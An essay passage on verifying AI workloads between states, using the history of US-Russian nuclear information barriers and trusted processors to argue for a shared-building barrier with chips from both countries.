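Advocates of AI verification sometimes say that the United States and Russia, despite decades of arms control, never agreed on a chip both could trust. They use this to argue for devices, such as the Secure Gateway Device, that keep each side's electronics separate.

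The claim is probably right as a description of the outcome. Sandia developed a "trusted processor" for radiation measurements, and VNIITF evaluated it and then began developing its own. Kryukov and colleagues described the Russian design in 2007. In 2019, Kütt and Glaser wrote that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted information barrier.

The two governments did not try and fail to agree on a common chip. Kryukov and colleagues, including Keith Tolk of Sandia, attributed the strict limits on their design to the sensitivity of the measurements. They planned to buy ordinary parts from different makers on the open market rather than manufacture a secure chip, which would make it harder for either government to tamper with the parts. The two countries did agree on the requirements for a complete measuring system, the AVNG, including its computers. American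 observers gained some confidence in it, but they saw it measure only unclassified reference plutonium, and no treaty ever required either country to rely on it.

This also explains how the Trilateral Initiative's working group could find no technical obstacle while Kütt and Glaser found no accepted system. The group concluded that the IAEA could carry out a limited inspection without learning secrets. It did not show that two suspicious governments would believe the result when real warheads were at stake, and the project ended for political reasons before anyone could find out.

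AI verification can do some tasks, such as calculating hashes, without a shared chip, but recomputation is harder to do that way. To rerun a modern AI workload, a neutral data centre needs modern AI chips with billions of transistors, and a 6502 or a set of 500 parts cannot replace them. States could instead put the information barrier around the whole building. They would let in the host's data, allow only a few agreed results out, and run the same work on chips from both countries to check whether the answers matched. A hidden function in one chip could still corrupt a result, but it could not easily send secrets out of the building.
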